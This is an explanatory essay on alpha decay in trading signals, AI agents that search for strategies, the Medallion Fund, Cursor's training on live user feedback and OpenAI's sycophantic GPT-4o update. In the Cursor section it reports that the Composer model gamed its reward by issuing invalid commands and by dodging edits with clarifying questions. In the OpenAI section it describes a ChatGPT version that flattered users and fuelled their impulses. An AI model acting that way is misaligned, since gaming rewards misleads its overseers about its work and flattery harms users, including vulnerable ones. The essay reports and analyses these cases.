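Suppose a researcher suspects that shares which rose over the past year tend to keep rising for a few more months. The researcher turns this idea into a signal, a number that ranks every share using only information available on the day. Here the signal is each share's return over the past year.

The firm then runs a backtest, a simulation of what the rule would have earned on past prices. The usual version buys the fifth of shares that rank highest each month and sells short the fifth that rank lowest, which means borrowing those shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. If the whole market rises or falls, gains and losses on the two groups roughly cancel out, so the remaining return comes mostly from the signal. If the rule does well, the firm trades it with a small amount of real money, then more, and retires it when its returns drop.

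The firm is looking for alpha, the return beyond what its risk would explain. If a fund gains 12% in a year when an ordinary mix of shares with the same exposure to the market gains 9%, its alpha is 3%. Traders also call the signals "alphas".

Alpha fades because trading on a signal changes prices. Suppose a share at $100 will predictably reach $101 next week. The first trader to notice earns a dollar a share. Once several traders notice, their buying pushes the price to $100.80, which leaves 20 cents for anyone who comes later. A trading signal therefore earns less with each firm that uses it, whereas Bing's ad headlines would have kept working if Google had copied them.

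### How trying many signals produces false ones

Share prices move so much at random that a worthless trading rule can look good for years. Traders usually judge a rule by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. A rule that beats government bonds by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

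In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated what happens when a researcher tries several worthless rules and keeps the best. With 10 rules and one year of data, the winner's measured Sharpe ratio averages 1.57, even though its true ratio is zero. With five years of data, 45 rules are enough to produce a winner with a measured ratio of 1. The table applies the same formula to larger searches.

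| Worthless rules tried | Best Sharpe ratio expected, 1 year of data | 5 years of data | Years of data needed to bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 24 |

Bing's winning tests also looked better than they were, but Bing could repeat a surprising test on new users the next week. A trading firm has only one price history to test on. With more researchers and computers, it can try a million rules instead of a thousand, but it can't buy another 13 years of prices. Money therefore buys less reliable learning in trading than in web search.

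The usual safeguard is to hold back some of the data and test the winning rule on it. Bailey and his co-authors point out that this doesn't account for how many rules the researcher tried first, and analysts rarely report that number.

### What happened to 97 published signals

A signal may stop working because it was a fluke or because competitors have traded it away. To tell these explanations apart, McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 signals from 80 academic studies and tracked each through three periods: the years covered by the original study, the gap between the end of its data and its publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication.

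If a signal was pure luck, its return should vanish as soon as the original data ends, since the researcher couldn't have picked it for how it performed later. If it was real and competitors learned of it from the journal, its return should last until publication and then fall.

| Period | If the signals were only luck | If they were real and readers traded them all away | What McLean and Pontiff found |
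|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 0.58% a month | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| After the data, before publication | 0 | 0.58% | 0.43% (26% lower) |
| After publication | 0 | 0 | 0.24% (58% lower) |

Luck can account for at most 26 points of the decline, because some traders will have read drafts before publication and started using the signals. Competition therefore accounts for at least the other 32 points, so it probably did more damage to these signals than luck did.

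Other evidence points to trading as the cause. After a signal was published, investors traded the shares it covered more heavily and sold short more of those it marked as overpriced. Its returns also began to move more closely with those of other published signals, as they would if the same funds were using all of them. When McLean and Pontiff compared each signal with the average signal in the same month, the decline was nearly as large, at 53%, so a general decline over time was not the main cause.

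Even some of the 26% may not be luck. Returns stayed the same in the first 12 months after the original data ended, whereas any returns due to luck should have disappeared immediately. The yearly figures are noisy, though, and McLean and Pontiff advise caution.

About two-fifths of the original return remained after publication. Returns fell least for signals that rely on small, volatile or rarely traded shares, where trading is expensive enough to keep competitors away.

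### Disputes over luck and competition

Researchers still dispute how many signals were ever real. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026), a paper on screening trading strategies, reports that Hou and co-authors rebuilt 452 published signals and found that 65% failed the usual test of statistical significance. A stricter test, which allowed for the number of signals researchers had tried, raised the share to 82%. Harvey and co-authors argued for a similar correction, which would require a new signal's average return to be at least three standard errors above zero instead of two. But *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) cites work by Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, who found that most of the 153 signals they studied in 93 countries held up on new data.

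Foreign markets help test whether a trading signal was a fluke, since a fluke in American prices shouldn't recur in countries the original researchers never examined. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, followed 241 signals in 39 stock markets from 1980 to 2015. Outside the United States, the signals earned about two-thirds of their original American return in the years after the original studies ended. That would be hard to explain if most of them were flukes.

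But the decline after publication was clear mainly in the United States, where returns fell by 62%. None of the 38 other markets had a reliable drop. Jacobs and Müller conclude that competition caused the American decline and that barriers to investment protected the signals elsewhere. When they looked only at large shares or at signals that had earned similar returns everywhere, a drop sometimes appeared in major foreign markets too. Investors everywhere could read the same articles, so whether an edge lasted seems to have depended less on secrecy than on how easily rivals could act on it.

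Publication may matter less than these studies suggest. LeCompte, in *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade*, summarizes a 2024 paper by Jonathan Brogaard and co-authors that links 61% of the decline in 204 signals to cheaper and easier trading, especially after American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar in 2001. This is still competition, but it comes from cheaper trading rather than from traders reading journals. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) adds that falling returns alone can't prove crowding, because chance or changes in risk or costs can produce the same pattern.

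Whatever the cause, little is left for a large investor. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 published signals and calculated the median return before trading costs:

| | All shares | Without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% a month | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Even the 0.07% may be luck. After 2005, the signals' results varied only slightly more than they would by chance. The best signal earned 0.66% a month, which shrinks to 0.06% after correcting for luck. Chen and Welch think the signals were real discoveries whose profits investors have since traded away.

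A large firm might hope to do better by combining many weak signals. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, found some support for this. The average signal in their set of 177 kept some alpha after publication, but only for an investor who knew in advance how much money to put into it. An investor who had to set the amount from earlier data gained almost nothing from adding any one signal to a holding of the whole market, but could still profit by combining many. However, Chen and Welch cite estimates that such combinations earned 2.5% to 3.8% a month before costs through 2005 and have since earned between nothing and 0.2% after costs.

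### AI agents that search for signals

Finding signals was easy even before AI agents. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, had a computer form 29,000 ratios from company accounts, with no theory behind them, and keep those that had predicted returns in the past. The ratios kept 51% of their original return in later years, compared with 53% for signals from academic journals. The search also found many of the academics' ideas, in some cases using data from decades before they were published. If a crude search does about as well as academic research, clever ideas about public data are a weak source of advantage.

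AI agents take over more of the work. An agent proposes a reason why some shares might do well, writes code for a signal, backtests it and revises it. Each round is another attempt that can succeed by luck, and an agent can make dozens before a person sees any results.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that counts every attempt and applies a stricter standard as attempts accumulate. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 searched for strategies using 453 large American shares and 39 funds, trying up to 100 candidates per search. The system rejected every strategy they found. It did approve holding the market, so the test was possible to pass.

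Gencay also planted a strategy that cheated by using future prices. Its Sharpe ratio was an absurd 35, and it passed all the statistical checks for luck because its simulated profits weren't due to luck. The only protection was to build the system so that agents couldn't access future data. Language models pose a subtler version of this problem, since a model trained on news up to 2025 may have learned which shares did well in 2023.

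Google and Cambridge researchers found such errors in published work. *AutoScientist-Quant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier agents had picked their signals using results from the same period on which their developers later graded them. After the researchers fixed this, two earlier agents trailed an index of 300 large Chinese companies by 0.2% to 2.3% a year. The researchers' own agent beat the index by 1.8% to 3.5% a year after costs. That return is respectable, but the test lasted only about three years, and a strategy with no skill could easily do as well over so short a period. The agent's best risk-adjusted score was less than one standard error above zero.

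*VST* (2026), another agent system, kept the best 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. All 20 had Sharpe ratios of at least 1.5 on the data used to choose them, but their median on other data was 0.71. Some of the edge may be real, but less than half of what the search seemed to find.

These experiments don't show what the best trading firms can do with AI, because they used public data and daily prices, and GPT-4.1 was over a year old when Gencay published. A stronger model might well find better signals, but they would still have to be tested on the same limited history, and confirming a modest edge takes a long time. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of returns before its average return is two standard errors above zero.

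### Do hedge funds that use generative AI earn more?

Some hedge funds have gained an edge from generative AI, at least at first. Sheng, Sun and colleagues, in *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2024), inferred which funds were using it by checking how closely changes in their holdings followed the conclusions ChatGPT draws from company documents. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the adopters' risk-adjusted returns were 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than those of other funds. Most of the gain went to funds that employed people with AI skills. This fits the start-up trial, in which companies with the same AI tools got very different results depending on whether they knew how to use them.

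The study can't show how long the gain lasts because it covers a short period when many competitors hadn't yet adopted the technology. The shoe company, similarly, profits from testing its ads until its rival starts testing too. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites an industry survey which found that 91% of asset managers were using AI or planning to by 2024.

### Similar models may find similar signals

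Meng and Chen argue that AI will shorten the life of every signal. Funds train similar models on the same prices, news and company filings, so their models tend to make the same predictions at about the same time. When the funds all trade on those predictions, the profit disappears. Their trades also change the price data they train their next models on, which makes the remaining patterns harder to find. Each fund responds by spending more on AI, and this speeds up the process for all of them.

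Their model measures a signal's life by its half-life, the time it takes for half its profit to disappear:

**half-life = 0.69 / (normal rate of fading + extra fading caused by AI traders)**

A trading edge normally fades by 1.2% a month, which gives it a half-life of about 58 months. The extra fading from AI rises with the share of funds that use it and with how similar their models are. At 70% adoption and a similarity of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, the half-life falls to about 18 months, compared with the 5 to 7 years that Meng and Chen estimate for the period before AI. An 18-month half-life implies that AI traders add about 2.7% a month to the normal rate. If their models were half as similar, with all else equal, the half-life would be about 27 months.

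The 18-month figure comes from the model, and nobody has observed it in a market. It depends on the values Meng and Chen chose for adoption and similarity. Even their evidence that funds' holdings are converging, a 42% increase between 2013 and 2024, comes from a simulation tuned to match real filings. The normal rate is also questionable, because they based it on McLean and Pontiff's figures, which already include the effects of competition.

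The direction seems plausible, though. A mindless search through accounting ratios and decades of academic research found many of the same signals, so similar AI models probably would too. Systematically Biased's *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability*, a commentary on quantitative investing, also predicts that AI will speed up both the discovery of signals and their erosion. It argues that lasting profits will come from things that are harder to copy, such as cheaper trading and scale. Funds can also buy data that others don't have, such as the satellite pictures of store parking lots that some used to predict retailers' sales.

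### The Medallion Fund

The exception is the Medallion Fund, which the mathematician Jim Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, started in 1988. According to Bradford Cornell's *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2020), the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and had no losing years. It gained 152% in 2008, when stock markets collapsed. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), puts the average after fees at 39%. The fees eventually reached 5% of the money invested plus 44% of the profits.

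Luck can't explain Medallion's record, even allowing for the thousands of funds that could have had a lucky streak. By Bailey's formula, the best of 10,000 funds with no skill would have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7 after 31 years, while Medallion's was about 2. Its edge also didn't fade the way published signals do. Its returns before fees averaged about 55% a year in the 1990s and about 72% from 2009 to 2018, when it was managing far more money.

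Zuckerman describes a fund that makes enormous numbers of short-term bets and wins only slightly more than half of them. Robert Mercer, who later helped run the firm, put the figure at 50.75%. If each bet wins or loses the same amount, that win rate gives an average profit of 1.5% of the amount bet. Over 100 independent bets, the expected profit is only 0.15 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from luck. Over a million bets it is 15 standard deviations, so a profit is almost certain. The fund also borrowed heavily to enlarge its bets, so its returns reflect how reliable its edge was more than how large it was.

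Trading this way also speeds up learning. A signal with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years to prove, while one with a ratio of 2 takes about a year and one with a ratio of 4 takes three months. Renaissance could learn what worked, and notice when it stopped working, much sooner than a fund that holds shares for months. It also put all its signals into one trading system that every researcher could see and improve, while many competitors let separate teams keep their strategies to themselves.

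Secrecy kept those signals from spreading. The signals McLean and Pontiff studied faded after publication, but Renaissance never published its own. Its researchers signed strict nondisclosure agreements, and the fund paid them so well that few wanted to leave. When two of them moved to a competitor, Millennium Management, in the early 2000s, Renaissance sued. Zuckerman reports that Millennium eventually paid $20 million and dismissed them.

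### Why Medallion stays small

Medallion's profits don't compound, however, because Renaissance limits the size of the fund. Larger trades move prices more, so past a certain size each extra dollar earns less and eventually loses money. Renaissance has kept the fund at around $10 billion and pays out the profits. If $10 billion had grown by 39% a year with nothing paid out, it would have reached about $270 billion in ten years, far more than Medallion's kind of trading could absorb.

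The limit also explains who gets the profits. Renaissance stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993 and had returned the last outsiders' money by 2005. Since then, the fund has been almost entirely for employees.

Renaissance's other funds, which are open to outsiders, hold shares for longer and can take much more money, but their results have been ordinary by comparison. In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while the largest of these funds lost about 20% and two others lost more than 30%. The same firm, with the same computers and many of the same people, couldn't reproduce its edge in slower trading on a larger scale. This suggests that the edge is specific to one kind of trading rather than a general ability to predict prices.

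It is harder to say whether Medallion's lead also helps it pull further ahead. Its profits paid for better researchers, data and computers, which probably helped it find more signals. But this is one firm, and outsiders can't examine its experiments. In the lead equation, secrecy clearly kept *s* low, but the size of *f* can't be determined from the record. The fund's size is capped either way.

### Is this dominance?

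Trading profits have grown most in recent years at market makers, firms that quote prices at which they will both buy and sell and earn a small margin on each trade. Jane Street, a New York firm that trades with its own money, earned $20.5 billion in net trading revenue in 2024, nearly twice as much as the year before. In the second quarter of 2025 it took in $10.1 billion, more than any Wall Street bank earned from trading that quarter. Citadel Securities, one of its main competitors, earned about $9.7 billion in 2024.

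Scale helps a market maker more than it helps Medallion. A firm that handles more trades can spread the cost of its technology over them, and it sees more of what other investors are doing, which helps it set better prices and attract more trades. This loop could compound, but revenue figures can't show whether it does, because a volatile year raises every market maker's income and some of the growth came from business that banks gave up when regulations tightened after the 2008 crisis.

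Leading positions in this business have also proved fragile. In 2012 Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares, handling around 17% of the volume on the main exchanges. On August 1 a faulty software update sent a flood of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $400 million in 45 minutes. A competitor acquired it the following year.

In 2024 Jane Street sued Millennium and two former Jane Street traders, accusing them of taking a secret strategy for trading options in India that had earned about $1 billion the year before. It alleged that its profits from the strategy dropped sharply after the traders left. The parties settled that December. In July 2025, India's market regulator accused Jane Street of manipulating share indexes there, which the firm denies. If the regulator is right, some of those profits came from manipulation rather than better prediction.

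A trading fund can therefore stay profitable for decades without dominating its market. Medallion has beaten its competitors for over three decades, but with about $10 billion in markets worth tens of trillions, it leaves nearly all the business to others. It can't raise prices or shut competitors out, and most investors wouldn't notice if it closed. Two Sigma, D. E. Shaw and Citadel all grew very large during the same years.

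Market makers are closer to having that kind of power, because investors depend on them to trade. If only two or three were left, they could charge more for every trade. But a market maker has to win each trade by offering a better price, and a well-funded rival can undercut it the same day. Investors don't have to change a default setting or get used to a new product first, as they would with a search engine.

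## Cursor and ChatGPT: AI products that learn from live users

Renaissance could learn quickly because it made many short-term bets. A company whose AI product has millions of users can learn even faster. It releases a model, records how people respond, uses the responses to retrain the model or choose between versions, and releases the result. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, can finish this cycle in a few hours, yet it has lost ground to the companies that supply some of its models. OpenAI ran a slower version of the cycle on ChatGPT, and in April 2025 it chose a model that flattered people.

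### How Cursor turned keystrokes into training data

Whenever a programmer using Cursor types a character or moves the cursor, a model called Tab predicts the next edit. If the model is confident enough, the prediction appears as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a 2025 post on Cursor's blog by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model a numerical reward for each action and trains it to favor the actions that earn more.

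Cursor wanted fewer bad suggestions, because they distract people. GitHub Copilot, an older coding assistant, had handled this with a separate filter. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that the filter scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the last suggestion, and hid those scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back, in a repeating cycle:

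1. Cursor releases a version of Tab that behaves with some randomness, so that it tries different things.
2. It records whether people accept or reject each suggestion.
3. It converts each response into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero.
4. It adjusts the model so that actions with high rewards become more likely.
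5. It releases the adjusted model and collects new responses, because the method only works with reactions to the version it is currently training.

If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

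Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time, and a rival with a tenth of the traffic would need 15 to 20 hours to collect as much data. More users therefore let Cursor take more training steps a day, which is a source of *f* in the lead equation.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers used to accept 30 out of every 100 suggestions and ignore 70, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and ignore 49. That makes the editor more pleasant to use, but the model isn't predicting many more edits correctly.

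### From single edits to whole tasks

By 2026 programmers were handing whole tasks to AI agents, which read files, run commands and change code on their own. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) described how Cursor had extended the Tab method to Composer, its agent model.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Simulating a computer is fairly easy, but simulating the person who gives the instructions and judges the work is hard. Cursor therefore also trains on real sessions. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and converts people's reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, runs coding tests to check that the model hasn't become worse at something else, and releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

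In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are large compared with Bing's, where the average change had almost no effect, but Composer was a much newer product with more left to fix. Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error or how many versions it took to achieve the gains.

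If each version improved the first measure by just 0.1% and the gains compounded, releasing a new version every five hours for a month would raise it by about 15%, several times what Cursor reported. Either the comparison covered only a short run of versions or most versions added very little.

Composer also learned to earn rewards without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's staff noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

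Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but a person who needs working code complains. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition mostly holds for code, which either works or doesn't, but less well for conversation.

The feedback may also become scarcer. People currently respond within about an hour of an edit, but check-ins may come only every few hours as agents take on longer jobs. Cursor expects this less frequent feedback to be more informative, because people will be assessing finished work. It is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would be a move toward what Hagiu and Wright call per-user learning.

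### Losing ground to its suppliers

Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both now sell their own coding agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports how many professional developers use each tool at work, based on a survey of more than 15,000 of them worldwide.

| Tool | Made by | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
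| Claude Code | Anthropic | 18% | 39% |
| Codex | OpenAI | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | Cursor | 18% | 12% |

Cursor and Claude Code were level in January, and by the summer Claude Code had more than three times as many users. Cursor lost a third of its share even though more developers had heard of it (75%, up from 69%). Its share fell most in China, from 28% to 16%. GitHub Copilot, which also tests new versions on live users, fell from 29% to 21% over a year. JetBrains sells competing coding tools, and the January figures appear to come from a separate survey. Small differences may therefore mean little, but Claude Code's rise is too large to explain this way.

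The pattern is similar in public code repositories. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts work on the code-sharing site GitHub that can be traced to a particular agent. Claude Code accounted for 83% of this work by December 1, 2026, up from 77% in late August, according to an earlier edition. If these are running totals, Claude Code produced about 92% of the work added in between. Cursor was still in the top three agents, which together made up 94%. The count uses different units for different agents and leaves out private code, where most companies work. It also misses Tab suggestions, which become part of the programmer's own work once accepted.

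The training loop may have slowed Cursor's decline, but it didn't prevent it. One likely reason is that hundreds of millions of daily reactions to Tab taught Cursor when to suggest the next line, which became less valuable once people wanted an agent to do the whole job. This is decay in the lead equation. Another likely reason is that a company reselling someone else's model has to pay the supplier, which can offer the same model in its own product at cost. Anthropic also now collects more agent usage data than Cursor does, which would give it an advantage if that data matters.

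The method has also spread. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes how an open-source team rebuilt the loop in a free code editor plugin. The plugin records a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if they type something else or do nothing for ten seconds. Anyone can copy this method, but it is of limited use without Cursor's traffic.

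### Why Cursor sold itself

Cursor needed a capable model as well as its usage data. It built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 rivaled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of their price. That supports Hagiu's point that challengers can start from open models, but Cursor's rivals can start from the same one.

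To go further, Cursor needed far more computing power. In April, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, obtained the right to buy Cursor or pay $10 billion to work with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). SpaceX chose to buy, and Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, confirmed in August that the $60 billion deal had closed. Cursor (2026) named access to SpaceX's large stock of AI chips as the deal's main benefit. By the time the deal closed, Cursor was offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI division, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

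On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract with Cursor because it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. It noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. OpenAI proposed November 12 as the last day and said it would not provide its newer models in the meantime. A company that depends on competitors' models can lose access to them at short notice, however good its data is.

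SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, so it evidently valued Cursor's users and data highly. It is hard to tell from outside whether the purchase is paying off. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI business took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, but that figure combines Cursor with other products and with computing capacity rented to customers, including Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code.

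### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's loop has more steps than Cursor's, and people make the final decision. Within a year of introducing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the version in ChatGPT. Each combined many small changes to training that OpenAI had first tested separately. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fifth made ChatGPT sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they want to hear. It flattered users, but it also confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

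OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. For this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which can make sycophancy worse. OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked good.

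OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return each day, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

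| Check before release | Result | What it couldn't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Sycophancy, which no test measured |
| Safety tests | No obstacle to release | Most harms that didn't involve a malicious user |
| Hands-on use by experienced staff | Some thought the model felt slightly off | How many people it would affect |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users liked it and returned more often | Whether it was good for them |

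Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, managers chose good numbers from real users over the doubts of a few experts, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

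OpenAI began releasing the HH update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about its flattery. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

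The speed of the loop limited the damage, but the restored version, called GG, had a similar problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding. An A/B test compares a candidate only with the version in use, so a product can become more flattering with each update even if every test shows a small, welcome improvement.

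### Harm that an average can hide

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so that update alone can't explain most of these cases. Nobody has established how many of them ChatGPT caused. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given sample of conversations.

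An average across all users can rise while a group that small does much worse. By the rule of thumb in the first section, a test with about 570,000 people in each group could detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.084%. A start-up could never run a test that large, but OpenAI could have, if it had been counting these cases. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation.

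That first statement admitted that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as a post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum quotes it. The company then changed how it approves updates:

- Problems with a model's behavior, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now stop a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good.
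- Tests for sycophancy are part of the approval process. Anthropic had built one in 2022.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.
- OpenAI announces small updates too and lists their known weaknesses. It had expected the April update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance.

### OpenAI still counts who comes back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and better at recognizing people in distress. Some users said they had lost a friend, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a time. Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day when OpenAI retired it in February 2026. That was perhaps 100,000 people, and they protested again.

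The same month that GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company wouldn't judge success by clicks or time spent. OpenAI would still track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because people return to a useful product. But daily return was one of the measures on which HH had won. People also return to a product that flatters them, so return rates don't distinguish usefulness from flattery.

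Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. One goal attached to the message was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. ChatGPT already had 800 million weekly users, and so an enormous supply of feedback. If that feedback had been putting OpenAI too far ahead for rivals to catch up, Turley would have had less reason to worry.

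### Buying a testing company

OpenAI didn't always measure its products this way. Turley told the Times that when the company hired an outside firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, some colleagues objected. They were used to judging their work by how impressive the technology was and asked why usage mattered. OpenAI later bought that firm, which appears to be Statsig, a Seattle company that sells software for running A/B tests and releasing features gradually.

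OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig in September 2025 for $1.1 billion in stock, and made Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, its chief technology officer for consumer and business products. Four months earlier, an A/B test had helped OpenAI choose the wrong model. The company evidently concluded that it needed people who could help it test better.

The purchase of Statsig is good evidence that OpenAI values experimentation, but weaker evidence that experimentation gives it a lasting lead. Statsig sold the same software to many other companies, and competitors can rent a similar product or build one. OpenAI gained exclusive access only to the team, whose members can leave.

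### When more testing makes things worse

A proxy metric is something easy to measure, such as thumbs-up ratings, used in place of what a company cares about. Companies have to use proxies because they can't wait years to find out whether each change was good for users. How dangerous a proxy is depends on whether it rises and falls with the real goal among the changes the company is choosing between.

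The next table uses invented figures for illustration. A company tests candidate models and releases the one that scores best on a proxy. The candidates' effects on the proxy and on the real goal each follow a bell curve centered on zero, measured in standard deviations. Candidates that do better on the proxy tend to do better on the real goal in the third column (a correlation of 0.5) and worse in the last column (a correlation of −0.3).

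| Candidates tested | Gain on the proxy | Effect on the goal, if they move together | Effect on the goal, if they move apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | +1.6 | −1.0 |

Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 doubles the benefit when the proxy is sound and doubles the damage when it points the wrong way. The company sees only the proxy scores in the second column, which look excellent in both cases. Having more users also increases the damage from a bad proxy, because a more precise test picks the candidate with the best proxy score more reliably.

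A proxy that works at first can also stop working later. Thumbs-up ratings probably track quality well when the candidates differ in how often they make mistakes. Once most answers are competent, the ratings start to reward whichever model is most agreeable. This makes it risky for a company to train a model on the same signal it uses to judge the model. OpenAI trained HH partly on what users liked and then ran an A/B test of whether users liked it, so the test couldn't serve as an independent check.

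Cursor's model, Composer, could also exploit its reward, which it protected by asking clarifying questions. But this lowered the number of edits, which staff were tracking separately. ChatGPT's flattery raised ratings, preferences and daily visits, so none of the metrics on OpenAI's dashboards fell.

### How companies measure long-term effects

Technology companies have dealt with this problem for longer than AI developers have. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities who met for a day to agree on what they knew. Its standard example is a company that changes how it ranks posts, runs a seven-day A/B test, and wants to know how many people will use the service daily six months later. The paper notes that a chatbot company may face a similar problem when it changes its model or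 system prompt.

The experts' first conclusion is that short-run and long-run effects usually point in the same direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months 95% of the time. Microsoft couldn't find any experiment in which a clear gain later became a clear loss. The experts think published accounts exaggerate how often such reversals happen, because they make better stories.

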